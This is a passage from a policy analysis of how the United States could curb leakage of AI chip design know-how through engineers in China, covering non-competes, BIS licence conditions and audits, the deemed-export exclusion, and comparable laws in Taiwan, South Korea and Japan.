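A departing engineer normally returns company equipment and signs a reminder of their duty of confidentiality. The firm can also review recent downloads and ask where the engineer is going. These steps cost little and may expose copied files, but they don't stop the engineer from leaving with what they remember.

In Shanghai, American firms can also use agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, almost all of which are void under California law. Chinese law allows these agreements to last up to two years and to cover senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know secrets, provided the employer pays them. If the contract sets no amount, Chinese courts commonly award 30% of former pay.

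Suppose a centre loses 100 engineers a year, each earning $60,000, and holds all of them to two-year non-compete agreements. At any time it would be paying about 200 former employees $18,000 a year each, or $3.6 million a year in total. If design knowledge loses half its value every two years, what the engineers know would be worth half as much to competitors by the time they could join them.

A competitor can get round the agreement by hiring the engineer through an affiliate or offering the engineer enough shares to cover any damages. The American firm would also have to enforce the agreement in a Chinese court.

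### Control plans and who checks them

BIS can turn a firm's internal rules into conditions of a licence. An employer applying for a deemed-export licence must submit a technology control plan. BIS looks for six elements in it:

- commitment from management;
- physical security;
- information security;
- staff screening;
- training;
- self-evaluation.

BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) also require a yearly report. If the employee has left, the company must report the reason and the employee's new employer, if known.

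BIS wrote these conditions for deemed exports, but it can also attach conditions to ordinary export licences. It could require the same reports from a firm that sends AI chip designs to Shanghai, and those reports would begin to show how many engineers leave for Chinese competitors. Some licences may already require such reports, but outsiders can't see the terms.

The record of checking such plans is poor. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who audits BIS, examined the exclusion that lets firms share AI chip technology with Chinese staff in America without a licence (Commerce OIG, *Management Alert*, 2023). BIS said it relied partly on the firms' own controls, but it did not check whether they worked. The inspector general asked BIS to consider a plan to reduce the risk. BIS declined, apparently because it thought company controls and its own outreach were enough, according to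 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

BIS's position has some logic, because a leaked design can badly damage its owner, but a rival may gain more than the owner loses.

BIS is better at approving licences than at monitoring compliance with their conditions. Commerce OIG (2024) sampled 76 of the 17,801 licences for China that BIS approved over five years and found none that broke the rules. However, GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) found that the Commerce Department still had no programme to monitor the security conditions on deemed-export licences, nine years after the GAO had recommended one. A BIS official later said the bureau had done so, but the inspector general did not verify this.

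More recent audits also found weaknesses:

- In 2025, officials from other agencies told the GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS said the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.
- In May 2026, Commerce OIG (2026) criticised how BIS chose shipments for checks abroad, recorded the results and followed up possible violations.
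- In June, Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong.

The May audit dealt with shipments, which inspectors can find and count, but Commerce officials told the GAO in 2002 that they had no way to monitor a conversation between two employees.

Penalties for unlicensed sharing have also been light. From 2004 to 2009, the Commerce Department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for giving foreign nationals unauthorised access to technology, an average of about $164,000 each.

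### Making firms report their research sites

Nvidia's recent promises mostly concern hardware. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make companies that rent out its chips verify who uses them and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Huang told senators that Nvidia's chief security officer would now report directly to him. That officer could tighten access to designs in Shanghai, but Nvidia has announced no plan to do so.

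The government could instead require firms to report each research site in China, how many engineers work there, which design files each team can open, and how many people leave for competitors. These reports would not stop leaks by themselves, but they would show whether the problem is large enough to justify stricter rules. Reporting would cost firms little because they already hold most of the information.

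BIS already requires yearly reports from firms that share gate-all-around transistor technology with existing foreign staff. Extending this requirement to work that involves no controlled technology might need new authority from Congress. Auditors could compare the reports with payrolls and access lists. Firms might avoid a rule based on job titles by describing layout work as "support" or hiring contractors from a Chinese design company. A rule based on who can open design files would be harder to avoid. The government would also have to protect the reports, since a list of sensitive teams would be useful to hackers and recruiters.

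### Ending the exclusion for Chinese staff in America

Removing the deemed-export exclusion would affect Chinese engineers in California and in third countries such as India. It would not change the rules for Shanghai, because sending AI chip technology there already requires a licence.

The inspector general argues for licensing mainly because it lets BIS assess each person before the technology is transferred. He objected to BIS's failure to manage the risk resulting from the exclusion, but not to the decision to create it.

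The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) wants to keep the exclusion and extend it to codes such as 3E002, which cover some of the same design work. It told BIS that requiring licences would discourage hiring and delay new staff, even if BIS approved most applications. It added that the conditions on some existing licences were so strict that the engineers could not do their jobs. The association does not say how many licences this affected, but licensing would still add administrative work, because BIS accepts only one person per application and requires a full employment history.

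From 2004 to 2009, the Commerce Department licensed the release of technology to 3,178 people from 13 countries of concern, or about 530 a year. At that rate, licensing 1,000 engineers at a single company would take almost two years. BIS has more staff now, and it could exempt companies' existing employees from the licence requirement, as it did for gate-all-around transistors.

Firms could avoid a new requirement by hiring people with green cards or by deciding that a file does not count as controlled technology. Some engineers who could not get a licence would presumably return to China with the skills they already had.

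### Licences for design work in China

The government could require a licence for defined kinds of work, such as verifying or laying out AI chips, in addition to controlling particular files. This would close the legal gap for test code that engineers write in Shanghai. It would also let BIS set conditions for a whole team.

BIS did something similar with factories in 2025. It withdrew standing permissions from some foreign-owned chip plants in China and gave their owners 120 days to apply for licences to keep operating them, according to GovConExec. It later granted Samsung and SK Hynix licences for 2026. But those factories need American equipment, which BIS clearly controls. Its power over design work that uses no controlled technology is much less certain, so Congress might have to act first.

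A licence could require the firm to keep servers in California, bar work on unreleased chips and report who leaves. It could also require an independent audit, much as BIS requires independent testing of H200s bound for China. American auditors could inspect the servers without permission from Beijing, though they could not freely question staff in Shanghai.

This rule would delay firms' work, and they would be reluctant to rely on a team whose licence might not be renewed. They could avoid the rule by buying finished circuit blocks from a Chinese supplier instead of employing the designers.

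### Banning the centres

A ban would stop firms from training new engineers in China, but it would also put their existing staff on the job market. An American firm could try to limit this by offering its best engineers jobs in California, but a recent Chinese rule may prevent them from moving. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving if their departure might threaten the security of key industries or technology, according to Focus Taiwan's *中国の「出入国管理規定」あす施行* (2026).

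Authorities could easily see that an office had closed, but would find it much harder to detect a firm that kept the same engineers through an employment agency or paid a Chinese design company for their work.

### Taiwan's rules for people and factories

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to set prison terms of up to 12 years for stealing "national core key technologies" for foreign or Chinese benefit. The first list of these technologies, issued in December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. The chip entries mostly covered manufacturing and packaging rather than processor design.

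Chen's case was the first prosecution over chip technology under this law. In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years and three other engineers to between two and six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for inadequate supervision, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip* (2026). The fine gives employers a reason to ask what their recruits bring with them. Because the recipient was Japanese, the case is evidence that the law works against leaks within Taiwan, but not that it stops leaks to China.

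A separate law bars Chinese companies from operating or recruiting in Taiwan without approval, with penalties of up to three years in prison and a fine of NT$15 million. In 2021 the labour ministry told recruitment firms to remove advertisements for jobs in China. Investigators have opened more than 100 poaching cases since late 2020, but an employer can hide its origin by using local companies, as SecDev described Bitmain doing.

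Taiwan also tries to keep TSMC's newest processes at home. Officials have said factories abroad should stay at least one generation behind, and more recently two. In 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to refuse overseas investments on security grounds. Factories take years to build, so officials can enforce this delay more easily than a delay in sharing design files.

An American version might limit Shanghai engineers to working on chips already on sale. Engineers who left could then take only older knowledge to a rival, but the limit would also end most of the site's verification and layout work, which is done before a chip is made.

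Taiwan is strict about know-how, but in June 2026 it did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that in November the government was planning to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule.

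### South Korea's core technology law

South Korean law protects a list of national core technologies, which a minister designates after a committee of industry, academic and research representatives has considered them, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The list includes some chip design as well as manufacturing. Companies need approval to export core technology developed with state funding, and must report exports of other core technology.

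The government strengthened the law in July 2025. The maximum fine for leaking core technology abroad rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million), according to Financial News. Prosecutors previously had to prove that a person intended the technology to be used abroad, but now need to prove only that the person knew it would be, according to *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025). Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that authorities can also order a company to check whether it holds core technology and to register if it does.

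South Korean police sent prosecutors 9 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2021, 12 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. China was the destination in 20 of the 2024 cases, according to Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms*. The increase may reflect more leaks, more policing or both. These cases all predate the 2025 changes, so they can't show whether the heavier penalties deter anyone. The newspaper calls the stricter rules a "double-edged sword" for companies, because they can also obstruct legitimate deals.

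### Japan's test of foreign influence

Japan requires permission to send listed technology abroad, including by email, and for some transfers inside the country. Before May 2022, a foreign engineer who took a job in Japan generally counted as a resident, so the employer could share controlled technology with them freely. Employers now need permission to share it with a resident who is under strong foreign influence, for example through a contract with a foreign company or because a foreign government provides at least a quarter of the person's income. The rule can also apply to Japanese citizens.

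The maximum sentence is usually seven years, or ten if the technology relates to weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors have also used Japan's trade secrets law. In February 2025 a Tokyo court gave a Chinese researcher at a state laboratory a suspended sentence for emailing research on fluorine compounds to a Chinese company.

The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that deemed exports are unique to American rules and put American firms at a disadvantage. Japan has a similar rule, which weakens that claim, although Japan's rule depends on who influences an engineer rather than on the engineer's nationality. An American version of Japan's rule could exempt most Chinese staff in California while still covering someone paid by a Chinese state talent programme. However, firms would have to rely largely on employees to disclose such ties.

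### What would not carry over to the United States

Taiwan and South Korea mainly protect know-how within their own borders, where police can seize phones and question witnesses. American officials have no such powers in Shanghai, and heavier sentences would not change that. The US Economic Espionage Act already allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The law applies to a foreigner's conduct abroad only if some act that furthered the crime took place in the United States. Prosecutors could argue that downloading a file from a California server qualifies, which is another reason to keep designs there.

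Labour law also differs between countries. A 2022 South Korean law lets companies in strategic industries name key specialists, agree with them on limits to joining foreign competitors and, with their consent, request their travel records. California would not enforce most such limits on changing jobs. US federal law also restricts how far employers can treat workers differently because of citizenship, unless another legal requirement, such as an export licence, obliges them to.

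### The options compared

Nobody has published a measurement of how much leakage any of these safeguards prevents, so the table compares only how they would work.

| Option | Route it blocks | Main cost | How to check it | How firms could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limited by task | Some copying; some design knowledge carried in memory | Slower work, frustrated engineers | Compare permissions with tasks | Broad job descriptions, routine exceptions |
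| Files on servers outside China | Bulk copying | Slower tools | Inspect servers in America | Local copies made for convenience |
| Logging and review | Deters copying; helps to trace it | Review staff, less privacy | Audit a sample of logs | Shared accounts, early deletion |
| Exit checks and paid non-competes | Some copying; delays moves to rivals | Up to two years of payments per leaver | Personnel and payment records | Leaving agreements unenforced |
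| Control plans as licence conditions | Copying and unauthorised access | Paperwork, training, audits | BIS or independent audits | Plans that exist only on paper; misclassified files |
| Mandatory reporting of sites | None directly | Low | Compare with payrolls and access lists | Vague job labels, contractors |
| Ending the deemed-export exclusion | Unlicensed access by Chinese staff outside China | Hiring delays, lost recruits | Licences and visa records | Misclassified files, hiring only exempt staff |
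| Licences for design work in China | Access to designs; some training of future rivals | Delay, uncertainty, perhaps a new law | Audits in America; limited checks in China | Outsourcing to Chinese suppliers |
| Ban on research centres | Future training and access at those sites | Lost teams, a sudden release of staff | Office closures and payrolls | Agencies, contractors, separate companies |
| Criminal law on core technologies | Deters deliberate leaks | Investigations, over-cautious employers | Police work, which needs evidence and jurisdiction | Hidden employers, conduct abroad |
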